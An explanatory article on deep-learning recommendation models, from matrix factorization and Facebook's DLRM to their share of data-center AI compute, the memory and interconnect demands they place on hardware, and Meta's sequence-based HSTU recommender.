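# Recommendation systems as the main AI workload in data centers before generative AI

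## How recommendation models came to use deep learning, and how DLRM works

A recommender system selects a few items from a large stock to show a particular person, such as posts in a news feed, the next video, an advertisement or an app in a store. Its central part is a recommendation model, which predicts how likely that person is to click on, watch or buy each item so that the system can rank them. Before chatbots, these models were the largest known use of AI computing at Facebook. In 2019 the company published the design and code of one, the Deep Learning Recommendation Model (DLRM).

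### Filtering, then ranking

When someone opens a social media page, thousands of posts may be relevant, but the page has room for only a few tens. In *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe how Facebook chose which posts to show in two steps. First, a method that takes little compute, such as logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability), reduces the thousands by orders of magnitude. Where that isn't accurate enough, a small neural network does the filtering. A larger network then scores each remaining post by how likely the person is to click on it, and the highest-scoring posts go to the top. Both steps must finish within tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The system kills any job that misses its deadline, and the person gets a worse list.

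Google's app store had the same problem with a larger catalogue. It held over a million apps and had about ten milliseconds to answer each request, too little time to score every app, according to Cheng, Koc and colleagues (2016) in *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems*. Even after filtering, its servers scored more than 10 million apps per second at peak. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described deep networks for both filtering and scoring. Companies still narrow their catalogues in stages. In *OneTrans-V2* (2026), engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, describe cutting around a billion items to thousands, then to hundreds, and then putting those in a final order. Tencent's engineers write in *TGR* (2026) that this kind of cascade has been the industry's common design for a decade, though they are now trying to replace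 parts of it.

A recommendation model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the formula on past examples (this person saw this post and did or did not click), compares each prediction with what happened, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the trained formula to answer a live request. New clicks keep arriving, so training is ongoing. To save time, Google's team started training each new version from the previous version's parameters.

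Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Multiplying 13 inputs by a 13-by-512 grid of parameters takes 6,656 multiplications and about as many additions, so roughly 13,000 FLOPs. The count excludes fetching numbers from memory, which is often the larger problem for recommendation models.

### From shared tastes to factorization

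Content filtering recommends items based on descriptions of them. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of Pandora, an internet radio service whose analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical traits. Collaborative filtering ignores what the items are and uses only people's behaviour. If people who liked the same films as Joe also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, the system suggests it to Joe. Collaborative filtering is generally more accurate, but it has no data to use when the user or the item is new.

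Matrix factorization is the kind of collaborative filtering that beat such neighbour-matching in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. It gives every user *u* a short list of numbers *p*<sub>u</sub> and every item *i* a list *q*<sub>i</sub> of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. The predicted rating is their dot product: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. Training looks for the lists that minimize

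$$\sum_{(u,i)\in K}\left(r_{ui}-q_i^{T}p_u\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2+\lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

where *K* is the set of user–item pairs with a known rating *r*<sub>ui</sub>. The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second keeps the numbers small, so that the model does not simply fit the quirks of the ratings it has seen, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nobody tells the system what the entries mean. When Koren and his colleagues looked at the first two for Netflix's films, one ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama, the other from quirky independent films to formulaic hits.

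Plain matrix factorization has room for a user and an item and not much else, whereas a service also knows the time of day, the device, and what the person watched last. Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, extended the idea to any list of input features *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>:

$$\hat{y}=w_0+\sum_{i} w_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}\langle v_i,v_j\rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Each feature has its own weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and a short vector *v*<sub>i</sub>, and the dot product of two features' vectors represents the effect of combining them. Using a separate parameter for every pair would fail because most pairs never occur in the data. In Rendle's example, Alice has never rated *Star Trek*, so a parameter for that pair would stay at zero. But Bob's ratings bring the vectors for *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* close together, so the model can use Alice's rating of *Star Wars* (one star out of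 five) to make a reasonable estimate for *Star Trek*. With only a user and an item as inputs, the formula reduces to matrix factorization with an added baseline for each.

Neural networks were then added to these methods. Cheng and colleagues at Google described the problem as balancing memorization and generalization. A linear model with hand-made combinations of features, such as "has Netflix installed and was shown Pandora", memorizes which things go together but can't generalize to combinations absent from its training data. A neural network that takes learned vectors as input can handle new combinations, but it can also recommend unwanted items to people with narrow tastes. Their Wide & Deep model trained a linear model and a neural network jointly on more than 500 billion examples and added their outputs. In a three-week test on live users, it raised app installations by 3.9% over the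 finely tuned linear model it was meant to replace.

In that test, the neural half alone did worse than the old linear model on logged data but produced 2.9% more installations with live users. Its AUC on the logged data, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen installed app above a randomly chosen ignored one, was 0.722, against 0.726 for the linear model. A small difference on a fixed log is therefore a poor guide to which recommender is better.

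### DLRM, step by step

Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019) combined these parts into one model in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems*. The model takes dense and sparse features as input. Dense features are continuous numbers, such as a person's age. Sparse features are categorical, such as the IDs of the few pages, out of millions, that a person has liked.

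The dense features go into the bottom MLP, which outputs a vector. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of fully connected layers. Each layer multiplies its whole input by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant to each result. Between layers, the MLP applies a simple function, usually one that turns negative values into zero. Without this function, the stack would be equivalent to a single layer.

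Each sparse feature has its own embedding table, with one row of learned numbers for every possible ID. On paper, looking up ID *i* in a table *W* is a matrix product,

$$w_i^{T}=e_i^{T}W$$

where *e*<sub>i</sub> is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position *i*. In practice a program skips the multiplication and fetches row *i*. When a feature has several IDs, the program fetches all their rows and adds them up, which is the same as putting several 1s in the list.

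Facebook's *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems*, the guide to the released code, which shares the paper's title, includes a model small enough to follow by hand. It has four dense inputs and three embedding tables, with two numbers to a row. Suppose the first table stands for four pages and a person has liked pages 0, 2 and 3:

| Page ID | First value | Second value | Liked |
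|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05438 | −0.11105 | yes |
| 1 | 0.42513 | 0.34167 | no |
| 2 | −0.14260 | −0.45641 | yes |
| 3 | −0.19523 | −0.10181 | yes |
| **Sum of liked rows** | **−0.28345** | **−0.66927** | |

The three IDs become one vector, about (−0.28, −0.67). The second table yields (−0.06, 0.52), the third yields (−0.37, −0.22), and the bottom MLP turns the four dense inputs into (2.05, 2.87). All four vectors have the same number of elements, which the next step requires.

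DLRM now takes the dot product of every pair of the four vectors, as in a factorization machine, which gives six numbers. The dot product of the first table's vector and the dense vector, for instance, is about −2.50. The top MLP takes these six numbers and the two in the dense vector and reduces them to a single number *z*. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), turns *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. The prediction here is about 0.99, but it isn't meaningful yet because the guide's starting weights are random. The target for this example is about 0.70, and training would lower the prediction by adjusting the MLP weights and the rows that the lookup used, leaving unused rows such as page 1's unchanged.

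Rival designs differ mostly in how they combine the vectors. Deep and Cross, a 2017 model for predicting clicks on ads, combines individual numbers, including numbers from the same vector. DLRM combines whole vectors, and only in pairs. Naumov and colleagues argued that more elaborate combinations may not be worth the extra arithmetic and memory. Facebook's own models seem to have varied in this respect. In Gupta and colleagues' simplified diagram of them, the vectors are joined end to end and the top layers do all the combining.

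### Where the parameters are

The test model that Naumov and colleagues used for timing shows how lopsided the design is. It has eight embedding tables, each with 1 million rows of 64 numbers:

$$8\times 1{,}000{,}000\times 64=512{,}000{,}000$$

At four bytes per number, the 512 million parameters take up about 2 gigabytes. In the timing run, each example looked up 100 IDs per table, so it read 8 × 100 × 64 = 51,200 of those numbers, or one in ten thousand. The rest stayed in memory because other users' examples might need them. A fully connected layer, by contrast, uses every weight in every prediction, so a recommendation model's parameter count is a poor measure of how much arithmetic it does.

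The test model was small by industry standards. Gupta and colleagues found 4 to 40 tables per model at Facebook, totaling up to tens of gigabytes. For *Developing a Recommendation Benchmark for MLPerf Training and Inference* (2020), Wu, Burke and colleagues surveyed advisers from industry and universities. They put a medium-sized model at 10 to 100 tables with up to 10 million rows each. Large models had 100 to 1,000 features and 10 to 100 million rows per table, too much for one chip's memory.

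### The 2019 experiments

To compare the accuracy of DLRM and Deep and Cross, Naumov and colleagues trained both on a public log from Criteo, an advertising company. The log covers about 45 million ad displays over seven days, each with 13 dense and 26 sparse features. Both models had about 540 million parameters and were trained for one pass through the training data. DLRM was slightly more accurate on both the training data and held-out data.

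That is weak evidence that DLRM is the better design. Neither model was tuned much, and the margin was small and measured on a fixed log, the kind of test that had given misleading results for Google's neural network. The matched parameter counts also mean less than they seem to, because two models of the same size can do quite different amounts of arithmetic. Based on the layer sizes that Facebook (2019) listed when it announced the code, DLRM's two MLPs hold about 475,000 of its 540 million parameters, and nearly all the rest are in embedding tables. One prediction therefore takes only about a million FLOPs. The test does support the weaker claim that DLRM's pairwise combination, which takes little compute, did not reduce accuracy in this comparison.

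The second experiment measured speed. The 512-million-parameter model processed about 2 million randomly generated examples in 256 seconds on an Intel processor (roughly 8,000 per second) and 62 seconds on an Nvidia V100 graphics chip (roughly 33,000 per second). Embedding lookups and fully connected layers took most of the time. The fully connected layers took a significant share on the Intel processor but almost none on the graphics chip, which is very good at matrix arithmetic but still had to do the lookups.

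The fourfold speed-up does not carry over directly to production. A 2-gigabyte model fits easily in the V100's 16 gigabytes of memory, but many of Facebook's models did not. Random IDs also make the test harsher than real use, because real users keep returning to popular items, and a processor can keep some of those rows in its cache. To account for this, Naumov and colleagues supplied a tool that imitates the repetition found in a real record of lookups.

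### Why Facebook released the code

The company's stated reason was academic neglect. Naumov and colleagues wrote that the networks behind recommendation "continue to receive little attention in the academic community", even though recommendation still drove much of deep learning's practical success in industry. Facebook attributed this to a shortage of public information about realistic models and data. The data sets available to outsiders were not very good for studying such models. MovieLens, a popular collection of film ratings, has only user and item IDs as features, and Wu and colleagues pointed out that methods older than deep learning were often good enough for such data. The Criteo log was closer to real use, but large technology companies' data sets could be 10 to 1,000 times bigger than the public ones.

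DLRM's code partly solved this problem by generating artificial inputs, so that a chip designer could test hardware on a realistic model without data on real users' clicks. Hardware makers took up the model, and MLPerf, the industry's standard set of speed tests for AI hardware, adopted it. A descendant was still among MLPerf's training tests in June 2026, when NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* listed a training time of 0.67 minutes for it. MLCommons, the organization that runs MLPerf, has since introduced a version for inference called DLRMv3, which is built around the sequence of a user's past actions.

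## 2018 to 2020: how much of Facebook's AI computing went to recommendation, and what it demanded of hardware

When Facebook released DLRM, most designers of AI chips were working on other kinds of network. Much of the attention went to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and recurrent networks, which work through speech or text one step at a time. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) reported in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that most chip architects were speeding up convolutional networks, though these made up only 5% of the work on Google's own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Park, Naumov and colleagues (2018) reported a similar gap in *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers*, between the models that hardware researchers studied and the ones Facebook ran.

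MLPerf's early public benchmark for recommendation was a poor guide to the hardware Facebook's models needed. It used neural collaborative filtering (NCF), a small network trained on the MovieLens ratings. NCF spends over 90% of its running time in fully connected layers, so chips that multiply matrices quickly do well on it. Gupta and colleagues found that embedding lookups could take around 80% of the running time in Facebook's models, whose embedding tables were also orders of magnitude larger than NCF's. MLPerf's later DLRM test was more realistic but still simpler than production models. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that it has fewer than 2 million weights outside its embedding tables, against 137 million in one of Google's production models, and 26 sparse features, where Google's models have hundreds.

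### The 79% figure

Gupta and colleagues reported that recommendation models used up to 79% of AI inference cycles in a Facebook production data center. A cycle is one tick of a processor's clock, so the figure is a share of processor time, including time spent waiting for memory. Facebook ran potentially hundreds of recommendation models, but three classes, labeled RMC1, RMC2 and RMC3, accounted for up to 65% of AI inference cycles.

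The conference slides by Gupta and colleagues break this down further. RMC1 took 29%, RMC2 30%, RMC3 6% and other recommendation models 15%, which left 20% for vision and language. A backup slide has 16% for other recommendation models and 19% for vision and language. The total for recommendation is "up to 79%" in the paper's text, "over 79%" in a caption and "over 80%" in the slides. Since "up to" implies a maximum and "over" a minimum, the total is best read as about four-fifths.

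Recommendation also accounted for more than 50% of Facebook's training demand, according to *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (Naumov, Kim and colleagues, 2020), though there is less evidence for training. The paper also reports that the computing resources used for all training grew more than fourfold in 18 months, while the number of distributed training jobs grew up to sevenfold. The fourfold growth includes vision, video and language models, so it isn't a growth rate for recommendation.

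These numbers come from one company, whose main products were feeds and advertising, and they describe its use of ordinary processors (CPUs). Park and colleagues wrote that most of Facebook's inference ran on CPUs because they were available, flexible and quick to respond. A share of CPU time in 2019 is weak evidence of how a company would divide a fleet of graphics chips.

Later papers have often dropped these qualifications. *Deep Recommender Models Inference* (Ruggeri, Andri and colleagues, 2025) cites Gupta's study for the statement that recommendation makes up more than 79% of Meta's "total AI workload". But Gupta's figure dates from 2019 and covers only inference, not training. Unless recommendation's share of training was also near 79%, its share of the total would have been lower even then. *Machine Learning-Guided Memory Optimization for DLRM Inference on Tiered Memory* (Ren, Ma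 and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Meta engineers, makes a more careful claim of 80% of AI inference cycles "at some data centers". But it too uses the present tense, years after chatbots changed what those data centers do.

### Google and Alibaba

A second paper from the Facebook group, Gupta, Hsia and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRecSys*, put the company's share at "over 70%" and added that Google, Amazon and Alibaba had similar demands, without giving figures for them. Google's own papers allow a partial check. Jouppi and colleagues collected four snapshots of what its TPUs were doing:

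| Date | Work counted | MLP or DLRM | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Inference | 61% | 29% | 5% | – |
| April 2019 | Training and inference | 27% | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| February 2020 | Inference | 25% | 29% | 18% | 28% |
| October 2022 | Training | 24% | 2% | 12% | 57% |

(The transformer is the design behind today's large language models, which made up 31 of the 57 points in 2022.)

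The 61% for 2016 covers every multilayer perceptron on Google's chips, whatever its purpose, so it is only an upper limit for recommendation, even though it resembles Facebook's result. The closest match to Facebook's measurement in both date and type is February 2020, when the share was 25%, slightly behind recurrent networks and transformers. Google used such models for advertising, search ranking, YouTube and its app store, and they were a large part of its workload but not the dominant one.

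However, Google counted TPUs in use, whereas Facebook counted processor cycles, mostly on CPUs. The table therefore omits any recommendation models that Google served from CPUs. Models with huge embedding tables were the most likely to have stayed on CPUs, so recommendation's true share of Google's inference could have been well above a quarter.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, analysed six months of jobs from 2025 on a shared Alibaba cluster of 155,410 AI chips. Recommendation made up 63% of online inference, which answers live requests. Generative AI made up 71% of training and 98% of offline inference, which includes model evaluation and data generation. Online inference was 54.6% of the workload and offline inference 21.6%. If these shares all measure chip time, recommendation took roughly 45% of all inference. The data exclude the pre-training of Alibaba's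 largest models, which runs on separate clusters.

Recommendation dominated Facebook's inference around 2019 and was still the largest workload in Alibaba's online inference in 2025. For the industry as a whole, the evidence supports little more than the claim that it was one of the largest workloads.

### Why lookups leave a processor idle

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs a program does for each byte it reads from memory. For embedding lookups it is easy to work out. Since a lookup adds up the rows it fetches, every number it reads goes into one addition. Facebook's test models stored each number in four bytes:

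$$\frac{1\ \text{FLOP}}{4\ \text{bytes}}=0.25\ \text{FLOPs per byte}$$

Using longer rows or more of them doesn't change the ratio of additions to bytes read. Summing 80 rows of 32 numbers means reading 10,240 bytes and doing 2,560 additions, which is again 0.25 additions per byte.

A fully connected layer can do more computation per byte than a lookup because it uses the same weights for every example. If the processor handles a batch of *B* examples together, it reads each four-byte weight once and uses it for *B* multiplications and *B* additions. Ignoring the inputs and outputs, that is 2*B*/4, or *B*/2, FLOPs per byte. With one example, the figure is only 0.5, little more than for a lookup, but with 36 examples it is 18. Lookups gain much less from batching because different people's IDs mostly point to different rows.

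Gupta and colleagues measured the intensity of typical layers and counted how often each had to fetch data from main memory that wasn't in the processor's cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. The fourth column below is the measured intensity multiplied by 85 gigabytes per second, the memory bandwidth of the newest Intel processor in their study. It shows how much arithmetic the memory could keep supplied with data.

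| Layer | FLOPs per byte | Cache misses per 1,000 instructions | Billion FLOPs per second at 85 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | 0.25 | 8 | 21 |
| Recurrent | 5.5 | 0.5 | 468 |
| Fully connected | 18 | 0.2 | 1,530 |
| Convolutional | 141 | 0.06 | 11,985 |

That processor, from Intel's Skylake generation, has 20 cores running at 2 billion cycles per second, and one instruction can work on 16 four-byte numbers at once. If each core completes just one 16-number multiply-and-add per cycle, the chip's arithmetic rate is

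$$20\times 2\times10^{9}\times 16\times 2=1.28\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOPs per second}$$

Lookups are memory-bound, so they can use less than 2% of the chip's arithmetic capacity, however good the code is. The convolutional layer is limited by arithmetic instead, because memory could supply data for nine times as much arithmetic as the chip can do.

Even 21 billion is too high for lookups. In single-threaded tests, lookups read only about 1 gigabyte per second from memory, a small fraction of the available bandwidth. This suggests that the processor spent much of its time waiting for individual rows to arrive from scattered addresses.

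This is also why a workload's share of cycles can differ so much from its share of FLOPs. An hour of lookups uses as many cycles as an hour of convolutions on the same processor, but the convolutions can involve about 60 times as many FLOPs. The 79% figure can't be converted into a share of FLOPs without knowing the mix of operations behind it. Recommendation's share of FLOPs was probably smaller, since the image networks in the remaining fifth did far more arithmetic per byte.

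### Three classes of model

Embedding lookups took about 15% of AI inference cycles across Facebook's data centers. That was four times the share of convolutional layers and 20 times that of recurrent layers, but only about a fifth of the cycles spent on recommendation. The term "embedding-heavy" therefore describes recommendation models' memory needs better than their use of computing time.

The three main classes also differed a great deal. RMC1 is a light model for filtering. RMC2 and RMC3 do the final ranking, RMC2 for services with many sparse features and RMC3 for social media posts, where more of the inputs are dense. Gupta and colleagues ran a synthetic version of each on a server from Intel's Broadwell generation, scoring one user and one item at a time:

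| | RMC1 | RMC2 | RMC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for embedding tables | about 100 MB | about 10 GB | about 1 GB |
| Time per prediction | 0.04 ms | 0.30 ms | 0.60 ms |
| Where the time goes | 61% matrix operations, 20% lookups | 80% lookups | over 96% matrix operations |

RMC3 needs a tenth of RMC2's storage and takes twice as long.

Now suppose that someone builds a chip that makes everything except lookups instantaneous. RMC2 still spends 80% of its original time on lookups, so its speed-up is

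$$\frac{1}{0.80}=1.25$$

The industry was trying to build faster matrix engines, but even an infinitely fast one would make RMC2 at most 1.25 times faster. It would speed up RMC3 far more. Instant lookups would make RMC2 five times faster but RMC3 at most about 1.04 times faster, so neither improvement alone would greatly speed up both models.

Park and colleagues had this variety in mind when they called for hardware with high memory bandwidth and capacity for embeddings, strong matrix and vector units, and a large on-chip memory for small batches. No existing memory met both needs of the embeddings. High-bandwidth memory, the kind stacked next to AI chips, was fast but too small. Non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, offered cheap capacity but was too slow to use without additional techniques. Caches were also of little help with the embedding tables, because programs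 seldom returned to the same row soon and rarely needed neighbouring rows together.

Graphics chips weren't clearly the better choice for inference either. In *DeepRecSys*, Gupta and colleagues tested eight recommendation models from several companies and found that moving the inputs from the CPU to the graphics chip took 60 to 80% of the total time on average. Graphics chips did outperform CPUs on large batches, especially for models dominated by matrix operations.

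### Batches, older servers and shared machines

A data center has to rank as many items as it can before a deadline, so throughput matters as well as the time for one prediction. Gupta and colleagues compared three generations of Intel server that Facebook used at the same time: Haswell, Broadwell and Skylake, from oldest to newest. With batches of 16, Broadwell was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as Haswell, which had slower memory, and 1.4 to 1.65 times as fast as Skylake, which had a slower clock.

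Skylake's advantage is its wider arithmetic instructions, which help only with large batches. It became the fastest at batches of 64 for RMC3 and at least 128 for the other two classes. Even then, it ran RMC1 only 1.3 times as fast as Broadwell, although its instructions handle twice as many numbers at once, because batching had made the fully connected layers efficient and left lookups as the bottleneck.

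Facebook also ran several models on one server. With eight copies running together, each prediction took 1.3 times as long for RMC1, 2.6 times for RMC2 and 1.6 times for RMC3. RMC2 slowed the most because its lookups, which took three times as long, compete for the same memory. Eight copies of RMC2 still complete about three times as much work as one, so running them together is worthwhile if the slower predictions meet their deadline.

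Sharing also made response times less predictable. In production, one fully connected layer of fixed size took about 40, 58 or 75 microseconds on Broadwell, depending on how busy the machine was, and about 45 on Skylake. Unlike Skylake, Broadwell removes data from each core's private cache whenever the shared cache discards it to make room, so one model's scattered lookups can slow down another model's arithmetic.

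Most of these measurements come from synthetic models. Gupta and colleagues gave an example RMC1 configuration with five tables, each with 100,000 rows, 32 numbers per row and 80 lookups. Together the tables take up 64 megabytes. The general shape is realistic, but the tests ran each model with one software worker and one thread, and did not reproduce the variation in response times seen in production. Real lookups also repeat some IDs, and how often they did so varied widely between Facebook's services.

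The published numbers are not quite consistent. RMC2 took 30% of AI inference cycles, and its synthetic version spent 80% of its time on lookups. Together, these figures imply that RMC2's lookups alone took 24% of all cycles, well above the 15% that Facebook measured for lookups across every model. With batching, lookups also took around 80% of RMC1's time, which would bring the total to 47%. Either the two breakdowns cover different sets of machines, or the synthetic models spend more of their time on lookups than the typical production model in their class. In the second case, faster matrix arithmetic could have sped up much of what Facebook actually ran by more than the 1.25 times limit calculated from the synthetic RMC2.

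## 2020 to 2026: machines built for recommendation, and recommenders that resemble language models

Inference only reads the embedding tables, but training must also update them, even when they are too large for one chip. A table with 20 million rows of 200 four-byte numbers, a realistic size for Facebook in 2020, takes up 16 gigabytes, the entire memory of a V100 graphics chip.

### One training step on eight devices

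Engineers divide training among devices in two ways. In data parallelism, every device has a full copy of the model and trains on different examples. In model parallelism, each device holds a different part of the model. Naumov and colleagues explained in a 2020 paper on training that a DLRM needs both. Its tables are too large to copy onto every device, so the system splits them across devices, but its MLPs are small enough for every device to have a copy.

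Suppose that eight devices hold 40 tables, five on each, and train on a batch of 800 examples. One step goes like this:

1. Each device looks up rows in its own five tables for all 800 examples, and adds up the rows for each example and table.
2. Each device will run the MLPs on only 100 of the examples, but for those it needs vectors from all 40 tables. Every device therefore sends each of the others 500 vectors (five tables times 100 examples). This exchange is an all-to-all.
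3. Each device runs the MLPs and works backward from its prediction errors to find the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the error.
4. A second all-to-all returns the gradients for the looked-up vectors to the devices that hold the tables, and those devices update the rows.
5. Each copy of the MLPs has gradients from only 100 examples. An all-reduce adds up the gradients from all eight devices and gives every device the total, so that the copies stay identical.

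Most AI training uses the all-reduce, and devices can do other calculations while it runs. The all-to-all is harder to overlap with other calculations because the top layers can't start until the vectors arrive, as Mudigere, Hao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models*.

It also depends more on how the devices are wired. Naumov and colleagues compared a ring, in which each device has links to two neighbours, with a layout in which every pair has a direct link. If each device exchanges *M* bytes and has a total bandwidth of *B*, a large all-to-all among eight devices takes

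$$\text{ring: }\frac{16}{8}\cdot\frac{M}{B}\qquad\text{direct links: }\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{M}{B}$$

The 16 is the sum of the distances in a ring, where the other seven devices are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 links away. The ring takes about 2.3 times as long for the all-to-all but is equally fast for a large all-reduce. A machine designed for models that need only all-reduce could therefore be a poor choice for recommendation.

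### Zion and ZionEX

Facebook introduced a training machine called Zion in 2019. It combined eight CPUs with eight accelerators (graphics chips or similar), and Naumov and colleagues gave approximate totals for each group:

| | 8 CPUs | 8 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2 TB | 0.2 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOPs per second | 50 | 1,000 |

The accelerators could do 20 times as much arithmetic as the CPUs but had room for only a tenth of the data, so Zion needed both. It could keep large tables in the CPUs' cheaper memory and run the MLPs on the accelerators.

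Zion worked well as a single machine but didn't scale well to several, because its network cards were attached to the CPUs. Every message between accelerators in different machines had to pass through a CPU and then the data center's shared network. Mudigere and colleagues described its successor, ZionEX, which gave each of its eight Nvidia A100 graphics chips (GPUs) its own network card and connected the machines through a separate network. The whole model ran on the GPUs, while the CPUs prepared the inputs.

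Splitting whole tables across 128 GPUs leaves some GPUs with more work than others, and one table may be too big for any of them. The ZionEX software could also split a table by rows, so that each GPU adds up the rows it has and the system combines the partial sums, or by columns, so that each GPU holds part of every row. It copied the smallest tables to every GPU, like the MLPs. Mudigere and colleagues tested three models that Facebook used in production:

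| | Model A | Model F | Model I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 793 billion | 12 trillion | 332 billion |
| FLOPs per example | 638 million | 5 million | 60 million |
| Examples per second on 128 GPUs | 1.2 million | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |

Model F has 15 times as many parameters as Model A but does less than 1% of the arithmetic per example. Even at two bytes per number, Model F's parameters take up 24 terabytes, while the 16 machines had 5 terabytes of GPU memory in total. Most of the model therefore has to stay in slower memory, and GPU memory serves as a cache for the rows in use.

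The table also shows that these models used little of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity. Model A's 1.2 million examples per second required 766 trillion FLOPs per second, about 2% of the 128 chips' peak for 16-bit numbers. Engineers call this share model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Model F's MFU would be only 0.02%. Measured against the A100's much lower peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Model A's would be 31%.

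ZionEX, a GPU system, trained Model A 40 times as fast as Facebook's previous system, which used 60 CPU servers. Those servers updated the model without waiting for one another, so they worked from outdated parameters, which reduced accuracy as more servers were added. Going from one ZionEX machine to 16 gave only about half the ideal speed-up for Model A, which spent much of its time waiting for all-to-all exchanges.

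### Chips for inference

Facebook's inference was outgrowing CPUs too. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported that the number of servers the company used for AI inference grew five- to sevenfold in two years. The paper described a system with one CPU and six small accelerator cards, each of which used 13 watts and had 16 gigabytes of memory. The cards and the CPU together had about 160 gigabytes, enough for most of Facebook's models if the software split the tables among the cards.

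The system could serve a recommendation model that had twice as many parameters as those then in use and needed five times the arithmetic. Even that model needed little arithmetic for its size. It had over 100 billion parameters but took only about 0.1 billion FLOPs to score a batch of 32 to 64 items. One of Facebook's image models had 44 million parameters and took 15.6 billion FLOPs to process a single image.

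Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, also began designing its own chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), in 2020. Meta (2023) explained that GPUs were "not always optimal" for its recommendation models at the efficiency it needed. Meta planned a full rollout of the first MTIA for 2022 but then decided against using it widely, according to the analyst Joshi in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*. Its successor, MTIA 200, was running at scale by September 2025, mainly for ads, according to a history of Meta's infrastructure (Meta, 2025).

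### The GPUs ordered for Reels

Short videos greatly increased the demand for GPUs. Facebook had mostly ranked posts from people and pages that a user followed. For Reels, its competitor to TikTok, it had to choose from everything that anyone had uploaded. In an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the number of candidate posts grew from thousands to hundreds of millions, and that a shortage of GPUs kept Meta from catching up with TikTok as fast as he wanted. He decided to order enough GPUs for Reels and feed ranking, then double the order in case another use for them came along.

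That something turned out to be generative AI. Zuckerberg said he had expected large models to need the extra chips, but probably for more work on content. He didn't say how many GPUs he ordered, so his account doesn't support the claim, sometimes drawn from it, that Meta bought its 350,000 H100s for Reels. That number was the whole fleet Meta expected to have by the end of 2024.

Meta built its first clusters of about 4,000 GPUs to train recommendation models, according to the company's 2025 history. A typical job used 128 GPUs, and no single recommendation model yet needed a whole cluster. When Meta began training large language models in 2022, it raised the size of a job to 2,000 and then 4,000 GPUs within weeks.

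### A person's history as a sequence

A DLRM reduces a person's past to sums and counts. Adding up the rows for liked pages loses their order, and engineers make up for this with hand-designed features such as the person's recent click rate on a topic. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), a Meta team, kept the history in order instead. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, they describe a model that takes in an item, what the person did with it, the next item, and so on. To rank a new item Φ<sub>n</sub>, it predicts the action *a*<sub>n</sub>:

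$$p(a_n \mid \Phi_0, a_0, \Phi_1, a_1, \ldots, \Phi_{n-1}, a_{n-1}, \Phi_n)$$

This resembles how a language model predicts the next word from the words so far. The team merged other sparse features, such as the creators a person follows, into the same sequence. They dropped dense features, such as click rates, because they reasoned that a large enough model could infer them from the history.

The model's layers, called Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Units (HSTU), are a variant of the transformer. Their main operation is attention, which compares each entry with the earlier ones and draws information from the relevant ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the history's length. A standard transformer scales the weights it gives earlier entries so that they add up to one, which makes it hard to distinguish someone who has watched two cooking videos from someone who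 has watched 200. HSTU omits this scaling because the number of relevant entries indicates how strong a person's interest is.

HSTU is the only model in *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, a 2024 comparison of generative models, that doesn't generate its output piece by piece as a chatbot does. It can process a user's history once and use the result to score many candidates. This and other efficiency gains let Zhai and colleagues serve a model with 285 times the arithmetic of Meta's production DLRM while handling 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second.

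In tests on live users, the new ranking model raised Meta's main measure of engagement by 12.4% and its main measure of consumption by 4.4%. The DLRM it outperformed was a strong baseline that hundreds of people had developed over several years.

The scaling result matters more for computing demand. Zhai and colleagues measured prediction error as normalized entropy, the model's error relative to that of always guessing the average click rate. For ranking, they fitted

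$$\text{normalized entropy}=0.549-0.0053\,\ln C$$

where *C* is the training compute per day. Ten times as much compute lowers the error by 0.0053 × ln 10, or about 0.012, and the team considered even 0.001 a significant gain. The trend held over a thousandfold range of compute. At the top, a year's training would use nearly as much as the whole training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Meta's DLRMs stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters, although with little compute they could still be better. The team called the trend a power law, but the formula they plotted is logarithmic. The two can look alike within the tested range and diverge well beyond it.

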